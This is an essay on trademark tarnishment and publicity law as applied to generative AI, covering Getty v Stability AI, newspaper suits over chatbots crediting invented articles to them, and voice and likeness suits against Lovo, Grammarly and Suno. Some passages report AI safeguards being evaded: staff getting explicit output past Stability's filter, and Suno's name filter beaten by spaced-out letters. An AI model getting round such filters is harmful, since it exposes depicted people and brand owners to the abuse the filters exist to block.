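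A survey like Nike's would be almost useless in a case about a generated picture of Ronald McDonald with a rifle, because nearly everyone would say "McDonald's". It would be better to test whether people who have seen the picture think worse of McDonald's than similar people who haven't seen it. Buccafusco and colleagues want courts to require this kind of proof, which is already common in false-advertising cases.

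The choice of comparison group also matters. Earlier researchers found that people who saw diluting advertisements took longer to match a brand with its product. When Beebe and colleagues showed the comparison group equally odd advertisements for other brands, the delay disappeared, which suggests that surprise had caused it. McDonald's should therefore compare people who saw its armed mascot with people who saw another company's armed mascot.

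### What a single exposure cannot show

In the film experiments, participants looked at each pornographic poster for five to thirty seconds and gave their opinions almost immediately. Buccafusco and colleagues cite advertising research showing that the negative effects of out-of-place sexual images fade quickly. A laboratory test could therefore exaggerate lasting harm, but it could also miss harm that builds up with repeated exposure. An image generator can produce thousands of different pictures of one mascot, and people may keep seeing them for months, including when they search for the brand.

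The altered posters and logos in these experiments also looked like jokes or knock-offs, whereas a generated video of rats in a McDonald's kitchen might pass for real footage. The experiments measured private preferences, but someone might like a brand as much as before and still stop wearing its T-shirt because everyone has seen the obscene version. Buccafusco and colleagues ran a small pilot with film T-shirts and found no general drop, but gave it little weight because it had only 303 participants.

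The samples were also unrepresentative. Fewer than 9% of the people in Linford's logo study had no education beyond high school, compared with about 37% of Americans. Mechanical Turk workers also tend to be younger and more liberal than the general public. Buccafusco and colleagues reply that young people who spend a lot of time online are the most likely to see such material. That seems even more plausible for AI images than for film posters.

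Defenders of tarnishment law can argue that reputation erodes too slowly for these experiments to detect. The sequel test could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points, but the observed drop was about 2.5 points, which would matter to a studio if it were real. If each degrading picture lowered a brand's standing by a tenth of a point, an experiment with a thousand people would not detect the effect of one picture, but a hundred would lower it by ten points if the losses added up.

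This argument shows only that gradual harm is possible. The losses may fade between exposures, and most of the significant effects in the two teams' experiments were gains. Linford and colleagues also assume that companies have better evidence than academics do of how customers react to their brands. A company that has suffered gradual harm should often be able to show it from its own records, so the difficulty of measuring such harm in a laboratory is a poor reason for courts to presume it.

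Infiniti was less familiar to participants than Mercedes, and it was the only one of the two whose link with cars clearly weakened. This may point to another weakness in federal dilution law, which protects only famous marks. If lesser-known names are easier to damage, the law excludes the brands that most need protection.

### Harm to people

The evidence of harm is stronger for people than for brands. Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, made a fake video in which a Dutch Christian Democrat politician appeared to joke about the crucifixion. In an online experiment with 278 people, those who watched the video a single time thought less of him than a control group did. Their opinion of his party did not fall overall, but it did fall in a small subgroup to whom the researchers had tailored the video.

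Video may not be the main cause of such damage. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested fabricated videos of public officials on 5,750 Americans. Up to half found the videos credible, but the same false stories were about as convincing in text or audio.

The contrast with brands therefore comes partly from whether people believe a fake or recognise a joke. A viewer could think the Dutch politician had really mocked the crucifixion, but few people would think *Titanic*'s studio made *Bi-Tanic*. Bariach and colleagues mention fake pictures of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories online. Such pictures could hurt him among people who think they are real. An obviously generated picture of a senator firing into a crowd may damage the senator's reputation no more than a rude logo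 damages McDonald's.

Sexual deepfakes are different because they can harm the person depicted even when nobody is fooled. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims, though this figure doesn't measure how badly the abuse affected them. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier research in which private individuals whose likeness had been manipulated in sexual contexts suffered at work and when looking for jobs.

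Researchers cannot ethically assign people at random to appear in pornography, so the evidence on how it harms them comes from surveys and victims' accounts. This evidence cannot isolate cause and effect as well as the brand experiments do, but it records harm to the victims themselves, whereas a brand can be harmed only through what other people think and do. An experiment that measured only what classmates think of a student after seeing a fake nude of her might find no harm, however humiliated she was.

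## Trademark lawsuits against AI companies

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is the most detailed ruling so far on whether an image generator can tarnish a trademark. Getty Images, the stock-photography company, took Stability AI to trial in London in June 2025 but could not prove that anyone outside a laboratory or a lawyer's office had seen a degrading picture. A court needs that proof before it considers how such a picture affects what people think of the brand, which is what the experiments on tarnishment measured.

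### Getty's watermark

Getty licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Each preview on its websites carries a watermark, a translucent grey banner with the words "Getty Images" or "iStock", the name of a sister site. Paying customers receive a copy without it. The training data for Stable Diffusion, Stability's image model, included many watermarked previews, and early versions learned to reproduce the banner in the images they generated.

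Getty had accused Stability of copying millions of photographs for training, but it dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its complaint about outputs that copied its photographs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. That left Smith to decide the trademark claims and a technical copyright claim over importing the model into the country, and Getty lost the copyright claim.

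### What UK law requires

Section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994 gives the owner of a registered mark three main claims. Section 10(1) bars a business from using an identical sign for identical goods or services. Section 10(2) covers similar signs that are likely to confuse the public. Section 10(3) is the nearest British equivalent of American dilution law, because it requires no confusion and applies whatever the defendant sells.

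To win under section 10(3), the owner needs a mark with "a reputation in the United Kingdom", which is easier to show than the fame American law requires. Stability admitted that Getty's marks had such a reputation. The defendant must have used a sign in trade, without consent or a good reason, and the public must connect it with the owner's mark. The owner must then prove one of three injuries: damage to the mark's distinctiveness, damage to its repute, or an unfair advantage for the defendant. Damage to repute, or tarnishment, occurs when the way people perceive the defendant's goods makes the owner's mark less attractive.

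The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The owner has to show that consumers of its own goods have changed their economic behaviour, or that there is a serious likelihood they will. For Getty, that would mean customers licensing fewer photographs. A judge may infer such a change from the probabilities and normal industry practice, but may not simply assume it. A British claimant qualifies for protection more easily than an American one but has more to prove about harm, because an American owner has to show only that harm to the mark's reputation is likely.

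### Why Stability was responsible for the watermark

Stability argued that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for whatever appeared in the pictures, and it had good precedents. In 2010 the European Union's highest court held that Google did not use a trademark by letting advertisers buy it as a search keyword. Later rulings protected eBay from responsibility for its sellers' listings and Amazon from responsibility for storing a seller's perfume. Under these cases, a company that only creates the technical conditions for someone else's use of a sign does not use that sign, even if it gets paid. This is a better starting point for providers than the American *Rescuecom* decision, which allowed a similar claim against Google to proceed.

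Smith nevertheless held that Stability had used the watermarks itself, because it was responsible for the training data, could have filtered out the watermarked pictures, and offered the model to the public as part of its business. Hany Farid, an expert witness, said that someone who paints in Photoshop controls every pixel, while someone who prompts an image model eventually presses a button and loses control over the result. Stability's barrister had told the court that the user was completely in control, but accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement.

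Stability's own filters also counted against it. One of its witnesses explained that the company's hosted service scanned prompts for celebrities' names and checked finished pictures for harmful content. Smith treated this as further evidence that users did not have complete control. It would still be a mistake for a provider to filter less, because she also held Stability responsible for version 2 models that people had downloaded, even though those users could remove the filters.

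The decisive fact was that nobody wanted the watermarks. Both sides agreed that a watermark spoils a picture, so it made little sense to say that users had chosen to include one. Smith contrasted watermarks with pornography and violent images, which users generally get because they ask for them. Stability would have a much better argument that the user was responsible if someone asked for an image of Captain Zap, the fictional cola mascot from the earlier examples, shooting into a crowd.

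Getty Images (2025) said after the ruling that responsibility for trademarks in a model's outputs "lies with the model provider". This fairly summarizes what Smith decided about watermarks, but it is too broad for mascots and logos that users request by name.

### The infringement Getty proved

Getty won part of its case under sections 10(1) and 10(2), but only for old versions of Stable Diffusion.

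| Version of Stable Diffusion | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 models, through Stability's own services | Infringement | Not proved |
| Version 2.1 | Not proved | Infringement |
| SD XL and version 1.6 | Not proved | Not proved |

The findings depended on a few pictures. A real user had generated one, which showed a Japanese temple garden with a slightly garbled Getty watermark. Another, of spaceships, came from experiments that Getty ran for the lawsuit. Smith thought some people who saw such a watermark would believe Getty had supplied the picture or had licensed its photographs to Stability for training.

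She had one good piece of evidence for this, a message that a user in the United States sent to Getty in October 2022. The user described a prompt that produced images with an iStock watermark more than half the time, and asked whether it was legal to use the images and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty.

Smith could not say how many other infringing pictures existed. Counterfeit handbags all carry the same fake logo, but a model generates each watermark anew, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a smear, so a court would have to judge each one separately. Getty had not estimated how many were clear. Milbank's *A Win for AI Developers?* (2025) calls the result a pyrrhic victory and quotes the judge's description of her findings as "both historic and extremely limited".

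### The evidence of tarnishment

Getty's main argument on tarnishment was that its watermark would appear on pornography, violent images and propaganda. It also complained about distorted pictures, which could make its photography look shoddy, and about fakes, because customers rely on its name as a guarantee that a news photograph is genuine.

The only pornographic examples came from Getty's experiments. Ms Varty generated the pictures with prompts such as "Miley Cyrus at American Awards, news photo". She did not ask for nudity, but some of the pictures showed the singer with her breasts exposed and a Getty watermark across the image. Getty put 19 such pictures in evidence. Stability pointed out that at least 1,000 images of Cyrus had been generated for the litigation, which would make the rate about 1.9%.

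Several witnesses helped explain how Stable Diffusion could produce explicit images. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images that included pornography. Stability filtered the data for version 2 with an automatic detector that LAION rated 96% accurate, so some explicit pictures would have got through. In April 2024 a professor warned Stability that its safety filter was easy to evade. A worried employee then wrote in an internal chat that two colleagues had produced explicit content "in like two seconds".

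Getty argued that if the models could produce both explicit pictures and watermarks, they had probably produced the two together for ordinary users. Smith called this "pure supposition". Getty had searched social media and its correspondence with customers and found no real examples.

Smith had been more forgiving about thin evidence on infringement, because someone who gets a landscape with a watermark on it will usually delete it. She thought a complaint was much more likely if a child asked for a picture of a favourite pop star and got a nude. She would also have expected Stability's staff, who were testing how to get around the filters, to mention watermarks on explicit pictures in their internal chats, but none of them had.

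She also doubted that Cyrus was representative. One of Getty's witnesses had recently learned that Getty's websites held real nude photographs of the singer. If Stability had trained on those, the model might have learned to associate Cyrus's name with both nudity and the watermark, which would not be true of most celebrities. Nobody from Getty could explain why Cyrus's name was at the top of the list of captions used for the experiments.

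Getty had even less evidence of violent or political images, and its experiments produced none with a watermark. It relied on a picture of Donald Trump, but it came from version 1.5, which was not part of the case. Smith accepted that distorted photographs might support a tarnishment claim if real users had generated convincing ones, but again she could not tell how often that had happened. There was no evidence that anyone had used the models to spread misinformation under Getty's name.

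Getty's claims for lost distinctiveness and unfair advantage failed too. It had suggested that customers would use Stable Diffusion to avoid paying for its photographs. Smith observed that anyone who tried this and got a watermark would still have an unusable picture, despite the effort.

### People who go looking for pornography

In the ruling on tarnishment, Smith distinguished between Stability's hosted services and models that people download. Stability could filter prompts and pictures on its own servers, and its witness knew of no complaint about an explicit picture made there. A downloaded model is more likely to produce pornography because its user can remove the safeguards, but users who do this usually want pornography. Smith thought that such a person would not take a stray watermark, which Stability's lawyers called "an artefact associated with their own peccadillos", to mean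 that Getty approved of the picture.

This is convincing for the person who typed the prompt, but less so for people who later see the picture on a social network and do not know who made it or why. Getty's barrister had raised this point in an earlier hearing at the Court of Appeal, arguing that the damage is the same once an offensive image circulates. Smith accepted, when discussing infringement, that the impression a mark makes on third parties after a sale can matter. She did not need to consider how watermarked pornography would look to strangers because there was no evidence that any had circulated.

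### Could a trademark owner prove it?

Smith left open the possibility of proving tarnishment by an image generator. She wrote that if British users had inadvertently generated pornographic pictures with watermarks, that would be "good and persuasive evidence of tarnishment". A trademark owner could look for such pictures or try to show statistically that they must exist.

The statistical argument depends on how many relevant prompts people enter and what share of them produce a degrading picture with a recognisable mark. If British users had entered 10,000 prompts for news photographs of celebrities, and the rate from the Cyrus experiments applied to all of them, they would have generated about 190 such pictures. Getty had a rate for one unusual celebrity and no figure for the number of prompts.

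A provider's records could supply the missing number, and a court can order the provider to disclose them. But these records exist mainly for hosted services, where filters should make offensive pictures rare. Nobody keeps a central record of what people generate on their own computers, so a trademark owner will find it hardest to gather statistics about the models most likely to produce offensive pictures.

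Evidence is easier to find against some other services. Journalists found an image of an armed Ronald McDonald, made with Grok, on X, so if McDonald's sued, it would not have to rely, as Getty did, on experiments by its own lawyers. But whoever made the image presumably asked for the mascot by name, which would make it easier for xAI to blame the user.

A trademark owner's best case would combine public evidence with a mark that nobody had requested. Image models add brands without being told to, as Malarz and colleagues found when they asked for German cars. If people regularly asked for images of a fatal crash and got a recognisable BMW, BMW could argue, as Getty did, that the choice of brand came from the training data.

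The trademark owner would still have to show a change in consumers' behaviour. Smith's remark about "persuasive evidence" suggests that she might infer such a change from pornography alone. A defendant could cite experiments by Buccafusco's and Linford's teams, which found little evidence that sexual images put people off a brand. A judge who took that research seriously would want sales figures or a survey of the owner's customers.

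### The appeal

In December 2025, Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the findings of trademark infringement in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. She thought most of its arguments were attempts to reopen the facts and none had a real prospect of success. Stability could still apply directly to the Court of Appeal (IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*).

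The judge gave Getty permission to appeal over copyright, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the appeal as an attempt to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement. The appeal gives Getty no obvious route to revive its tarnishment claim.

The practical results were modest because Stability had already retired every version of the model concerned when it gave an undertaking to the court. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that each side had spent more than £7 million by then and that Smith regarded Stability as the overall winner so far. Few trademark owners would spend that much for such a limited result.

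### Getty's American lawsuit

Getty first sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. It dropped that case in August 2025 and filed a new one in California, where Stability accepted the courts' jurisdiction. On 23 April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* allowed most of the California case to proceed. The surviving claims include trademark infringement, false designation of origin (misleading people about who made or approved something) and dilution.

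A ruling of this kind decides much less than the British judgment, because Thompson had to assume that Getty's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they could plausibly support a claim. At a hearing two weeks earlier, Stability argued that garbled pictures could not amount to infringement or dilution (Eslinger, 2026, *Stability AI Says Garbled Pics Don't Support Getty Claims*). Thompson thought that a distorted watermark might confuse consumers "to some extent", which was enough at this stage.

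#### Is Getty a household name?

Thompson's discussion of dilution covers only fame. Getty alleged that people make 2.8 billion searches a year on its website, that it serves more than 708,000 customers in over 200 countries, and that its pictures appear daily in major newspapers and films. It had used its name since 1995 and owned eight registered trademarks. Getty gave no figures for how many Americans recognise the name, but Thompson found it plausible that the general public does.

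Getty may struggle to prove at trial that its mark is famous. Its customers are mostly businesses, and fame within one industry does not count. Its search figures also cover the whole world, not just the United States. Thompson cited a case in which Pinterest, with 25 million monthly users, failed at trial to prove that its mark had become famous early enough.

She did not discuss whether the watermarks had harmed Getty's reputation, or even whether the alleged dilution was blurring or tarnishment. So although a dilution claim against an AI company has survived in California, the ruling does not address how to prove tarnishment there. Four months later, in its Bad Spaniels decision, the Ninth Circuit made clear that general theories about disgust may not be enough to prove it.

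#### Is an accidental watermark a use in commerce?

Stability also argued that it had not used Getty's marks in commerce. Getty replied that Stability displayed them on pictures it offered to paying customers. Thompson noted both arguments but moved on to confusion without explaining why a mark that nobody intended to include counts as a use in commerce, so that question is still open.

Thompson also rejected Stability's argument that a Supreme Court decision barred Getty's trademark claim. That decision stops people from using trademark law to complain about copied creative content. She held that it did not apply because Stability was distributing its own pictures with someone else's mark on them, and she treated the pictures that subscribers generate as Stability's goods. If other judges agree, a provider will find it harder to argue that its customers make the pictures and it only supplies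 a tool. The provider could still argue that a cartoon otter in a generated picture is part of the scene and not a trademark for anything.

The one claim Thompson dismissed may matter more for monetary awards. Getty had accused Stability of providing false copyright information, a claim that requires an intent to assist or conceal copyright infringement. Thompson accepted that Getty had alleged Stability knew about the watermarks, but Getty's own complaint appeared to describe them as accidental by-products of training. An accidental by-product is also poor evidence of the wilful intent an owner must prove to recover money for tarnishment.

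An AI company's knowledge may still affect the infringement claim. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) suggests that a company weakens its position if it learns that its model reproduces a trademark and does too little about it. A brand owner could therefore benefit from complaining in writing even if it has no immediate plan to sue.

### Invented articles under a newspaper's name

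A chatbot may invent an article and credit it to a real newspaper, an error known as a hallucination. Publishers say this damages their reputations, much as Getty said fake photographs would damage its own.

The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI is mainly about copyright, but it includes a trademark dilution claim. In one of the lawsuit's examples, a user asked an OpenAI model for an essay about newspaper reports linking orange juice to a type of lymphoma. The model cited a Times article by date and headline, but the paper had never published it. The prompt assumed that such reports existed, so OpenAI could argue that the user invited the falsehood.

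Eight other newspapers, including the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, sued the same companies in April 2024. They alleged that ChatGPT had credited the Tribune with recommending a baby lounger that its manufacturer had recalled after infant deaths, and the Denver Post with research suggesting that smoking could cure asthma. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss their dilution claims. As in Getty's American case, the newspapers still had to prove their fame and harm to their reputations.

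In a third case, *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, a group of publishers sued the Canadian AI company Cohere in February 2025 for trademark infringement and false designation of origin, but not dilution. In one of their examples, Cohere's model produced a false version of a Guardian article about survivors of the October 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, confusing the attack with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Judge Colleen McMahon let the claims proceed in November 2025, and Thompson later cited her decision in Getty's case. *Trademark infringement and AI* (Sookman, 2025) discusses Cohere alongside Getty's British case as a test of how traditional trademark principles apply to generative AI.

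Several publishers have made similar complaints about Perplexity, an AI search engine. Dow Jones (which publishes the Wall Street Journal) and the New York Post sued in October 2024 and included a dilution claim. Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times followed in 2025 with claims of false designation of origin. In August 2025 a court ruled that Dow Jones could sue in New York, but it did not consider the merits of the trademark claims.

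These publishers have a more plausible theory of harm than a brand whose mascot appears in an obvious joke. A parent might believe that the Tribune had recommended a dangerous product and trust the paper less. But the publishers may not need tarnishment law. If readers are deceived about who wrote an article, an ordinary confusion claim fits the facts and does not require the trademark to be famous.

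The publishers will also need evidence about real readers. If their own staff or lawyers wrote the prompts behind most of their examples, they will face the objection that defeated Getty in London.

### The missing lawsuit

None of these trademark claims centres on a sexual, violent or political depiction that a user asked for. Getty generated the sexual Cyrus pictures for the litigation, using prompts that did not request nudity. The false Guardian article described a massacre, but the publishers objected to the false attribution, not the violence. Disney has complained to AI companies about harm to its characters' reputation, but its lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney relies on copyright.

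Copyright is an obvious reason for the gap. A studio that owns a character can sue over a recognisable copy without proving harm to the character's reputation, and the damages can be much larger. McDonald's could probably bring a similar claim over a detailed drawing of Ronald McDonald, but Nike's swoosh may be too simple for copyright protection. A company with a plain logo and no famous character therefore has the most reason to bring the first real tarnishment case over a picture that a user requested.

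## Likeness and voice lawsuits over AI systems

Performers, journalists and private people have sued over their faces, voices and names, but no brand has yet brought a tarnishment case over a degrading picture that a user requested. Some plaintiffs have sued toolmakers, the companies that develop or run AI systems. Others have sued advertisers that used such a tool, which is easier because the claim resembles Bette Midler's case against Ford. Most rulings on toolmakers so far decide only whether a case may continue, so the judges assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

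### Apps with real people on the menu

NeoCortext makes Reface, an app that lets users put their own faces onto photos and video clips of celebrities. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company in California in April 2023 because its library included clips of him. Users of the free version received face swaps with a Reface watermark, which they could pay to remove. Young argued that the watermarked images advertised the paid version, which would make them a commercial use of his likeness under section 3344.

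Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023) explains that the court rejected all three of NeoCortext's defences at that early stage. The first was preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are copyright claims under another name. The court held that Young was complaining about the use of his likeness to sell an app, not the copying of footage.

NeoCortext's second defence was transformative use. The court compared Reface with a Hallmark greeting card that showed Paris Hilton as a cartoon waitress. The Ninth Circuit had refused to dismiss Hilton's claim over that card. Reface changed less than Hallmark had, because it kept a real photograph and swapped only the face. NeoCortext could still argue at trial that replacing the face removes the most recognisable part of Young.

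NeoCortext also denied that it had "knowingly" used Young's identity. Young replied that the app had gathered clips of him, indexed them in a database and offered them to users, and the court found this sufficient. The same argument would be weaker against a general image model, because its developer may have trained it on pictures of Young without anyone choosing him or listing his name.

Anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr paid two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, $1,200 and $400 to record short scripts, supposedly for research or internal tests. The clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic narration. According to the actors, Lovo then cloned their voices and sold the clones to subscribers under invented names.

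In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their federal claims but let the main state claims proceed. Gatto, in *Voices on Trial*, goes through the decision claim by claim:

- **Trademark law.** The claim of false association failed because the actors had not identified a protectable mark, and the claim of false advertising failed because they had alleged neither a falsehood nor an injury.
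- **Copyright.** A new recording that imitates an old one does not infringe it, however good the imitation. The judge also dismissed the claim over training because it was too vague, but allowed the actors to amend it.
- **Publicity.** The judge rejected the argument that New York protects only dead people against digital clones, and held that sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law cover clones of living people's voices. The actors had adequately alleged that their voices were recognisable and that Lovo had used them in both advertising and trade.
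- **Contract and consumer protection.** The actors could sue over the broken promises. They could also claim that Lovo had misled its subscribers about the commercial rights they were buying.

The Lovo decision helps working actors because the plaintiffs were not famous, whereas California's Midler rule protects only widely known voices. It may be less useful against companies that raise a First Amendment defence, which Lovo did not.

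A case against Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, concerns only the use of people's names. In August 2025, Grammarly introduced Expert Review, a $12-a-month feature that gave users AI-generated comments on their writing under the names of real people. These included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists, none of whom had agreed to take part, according to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026).

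The journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action in New York on 11 March 2026 under sections 50 and 51, seeking more than $5 million. Grammarly disabled the feature the same day, though not necessarily because of the lawsuit. As of late March, the court had not ruled. Superhuman could argue that it was only referring to the experts' published work, as a teacher might when telling a student what King would think of an adverb, but a teacher doesn't sell that advice under King's name.

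### Artists' names in prompts

Reface, Lovo and Grammarly each chose particular people and offered their identities to customers. A general model can respond to almost any name a user types. The first artists to sue over this did badly. Three illustrators, led by Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. They argued that the companies exploited their names by letting users request pictures "in the style of" an artist.

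Judge William Orrick dismissed the publicity claims that October. The artists had not alleged facts showing that any of the companies used their names to advertise or sell a product. They had also conceded that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular work in the training data, which made it harder to argue that viewers would think the artists had made it.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the artists left publicity law out of their amended complaint and relied partly on trademark law instead. Midjourney's chief executive had published a list of more than 4,700 artists whose styles the model could supposedly imitate, including some of the plaintiffs. Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that Midjourney had falsely implied their endorsement. So a company takes a greater legal risk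 by publishing a list of artists' names than by merely running a model that recognises them.

### The musicians' case against Suno

Suno turns a written prompt into a song with vocals. The major record labels sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024 but relied on copyright. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* notes that the labels made no publicity claim, although they mentioned outputs with recognisable voices. The right to a performer's identity normally stays with the performer, even if a label owns the recording.

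Independent musicians began to use the right of publicity against Suno in October 2025. The *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), filed in Illinois, combined copyright claims with claims over voices and identities. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a class action in Massachusetts that makes no copyright claim and invokes the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* counts 17 claims and notes that the musicians did not specify damages beyond saying that more than $5 million was at stake.

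#### What the musicians typed

The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) calls a performer's name a "retrieval key". It alleges that Suno built a system that connects a name to the features that identify a musician, then sold access to it. To demonstrate the connection, the musicians entered names with no further instructions.

Entering the name of Ed Calle, a Florida saxophonist and one of the plaintiffs, produced two Latin jazz songs with pictures of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. Entering the name of Jon Langford, who mixes punk with alternative country, produced a country-punk song with a shouted chorus. Entering "Buddy Guy" produced a slow Chicago blues called "Stone Blues in My Shoes", and the complaint alleges that its singer evokes Guy's tone, timbre and phrasing.

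If Suno imitated Guy's singing and charged for the result, his claim would look much like Midler's. Calle's claim is harder because many saxophonists play Latin jazz, and a picture of a palm tree identifies nobody. The musicians do not allege that any song copied a recording, and they disclaim ownership of any genre or style, so they have to show that Suno used something more personal than a style but less specific than a recording. FindLaw calls the theory ambitious because it does not require a photograph, an exact recording or a direct voice clone.

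#### Suno's defence

In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) lists Suno's main arguments, including that a prompt is the user's act and that nobody owns a musical style. Suno also said its training data had no field for artists' names.

The musicians had anticipated the argument about users. They say Suno created the capability before anyone typed a prompt, and that a user who enters only a name contributes nothing creative. They also say Suno's paid marketing partners advertised the capability and published tutorials on bypassing its name filter. If the musicians can prove this, Suno will look much less like a neutral supplier.

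The British ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI partly supports each side. The judge held Stability responsible for the watermarks because it had chosen the training data and users did not want watermarks. Suno also chose its training data, but someone who types "Jason Isbell" presumably wants a song that sounds like him.

Suno's lawyers compared a prompt to a human producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to Klein (2026) in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno argues that the First Amendment protects the use of a musician's name as shorthand for a sound. This is persuasive for the request itself, since a producer can legally say the same thing to a band. But Ford's advertising agency was liable when it had a singer imitate Midler for a commercial, so the musicians' case depends on what Suno sells in response to the request.

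Suno also says that users can't prompt its model directly with artists' names, because its software replaces them with descriptions, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The musicians reply that the filter misses simple variations such as "t a y l o r s w i f t". A working filter would give Suno a fairly good defence, because the model would receive only genre labels and no instruction to imitate a particular person. But the software would still have to associate each artist's name with those labels, and the musicians object to that association too.

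Finally, Suno argues that federal copyright law preempts the claims. It says that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, so state publicity claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". The judge in the Lovo case also found that copyright law permits imitation, but he treated this as a reason to look to state law for a remedy. The court in Young's case rejected preemption too, though neither ruling binds a judge in Massachusetts.

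These arguments help Suno less against the musicians' additional claim under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting identifiers such as voiceprints, and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Any violation would have occurred when Suno collected the data, so a better output filter would not cure it. The musicians would have to prove that Suno extracted something from their recordings that legally counts as a voiceprint.

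#### The amended complaint

On 24 November sixteen more musicians and estates joined the case, among them The Chicks and the heirs of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. Suno had argued that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. The new plaintiffs include residents of ten more states, according to Houghton's *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (2026).

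The amended complaint also covers v6, a model that Suno released in September and says it trained entirely on licensed music. The musicians respond that a licence for a recording does not include the performer's identity. They allege that v6 still produced trombone salsa from the prompt "Willie Colón" and put his name in the lyrics. The name's appearance there is hard to explain if Suno's software had replaced it with genre labels.

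Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November "in light of the amended complaint". The denial was procedural, as The Tokyo Ticker reports, because the musicians had replaced the complaint that Suno asked her to dismiss. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint. The ruling therefore doesn't support Houghton's claim that prompting by name is "rapidly becoming a major legal liability".

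### Elvis Presley's estate

Elvis Presley Enterprises and several music publishers sued Suno in California on 6 November 2026. They allege copyright infringement and claim that Suno's imitations of Presley violate Tennessee's ELVIS Act. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. The plaintiffs want damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno responded that it does not allow prompts that name specific artists and is strengthening its guardrails.

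Presley's voice is a better test of publicity law than Calle's saxophone, because millions of people would recognise it. The estate doesn't have to prove that Suno put Presley in an advertisement, since the ELVIS Act covers making a simulated voice available to the public without consent. According to a chatbot's analysis of the complaint, published in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the estate also invokes the Act's rule against tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness. That claim looks weak, because Suno can generate songs in many voices that don't resemble anyone famous.

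Copyright probably accounts for most of the money at stake. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the Presley suit and another by owners of Eminem's music seek hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. The Eminem suit is a copyright case, according to *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026). According to an analysis Hetzscholdt published, the Presley complaint lists 859 compositions, which alone would be worth about $129 million at copyright's maximum of $150,000 per work. The ELVIS Act has no comparable fixed award, so the estate would have to prove its losses or Suno's profits.

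### Sexual images

Musicians sue because imitations may reduce the value of what they sell. People depicted in fake sexual images usually object to a different harm, and their cases have relied less on publicity law.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 after Grok users made sexual pictures of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, described xAI as a public nuisance and its product as not reasonably safe. These theories come from the law on dangerous products and activities, and they let St. Clair challenge Grok's design and missing safeguards without having to show that xAI used her face to sell anything. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there.

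A publicity claim might help someone in St. Clair's position, because New York's statute protects a person's picture without requiring fame, and xAI charges for some of its services. But she would have to persuade a court that a picture requested by a stranger was xAI's own use of her likeness for trade. A product-safety claim wouldn't require her to prove this, though she would still have to prove that the design caused her injury and overcome any defence under section 230.

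Publicity law is even less suited to the class action against SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Stability AI over sexual images of children. Huo reported in July 2026 that new plaintiffs had joined it. Federal law lets victims of certain child sexual abuse offences claim $150,000 without proving any financial loss, so the market value of a child's face is irrelevant to such a claim. To use that law against an AI company, the plaintiffs would need to show that the company itself, and not only the person who wrote the prompt, had committed one of the listed offences.

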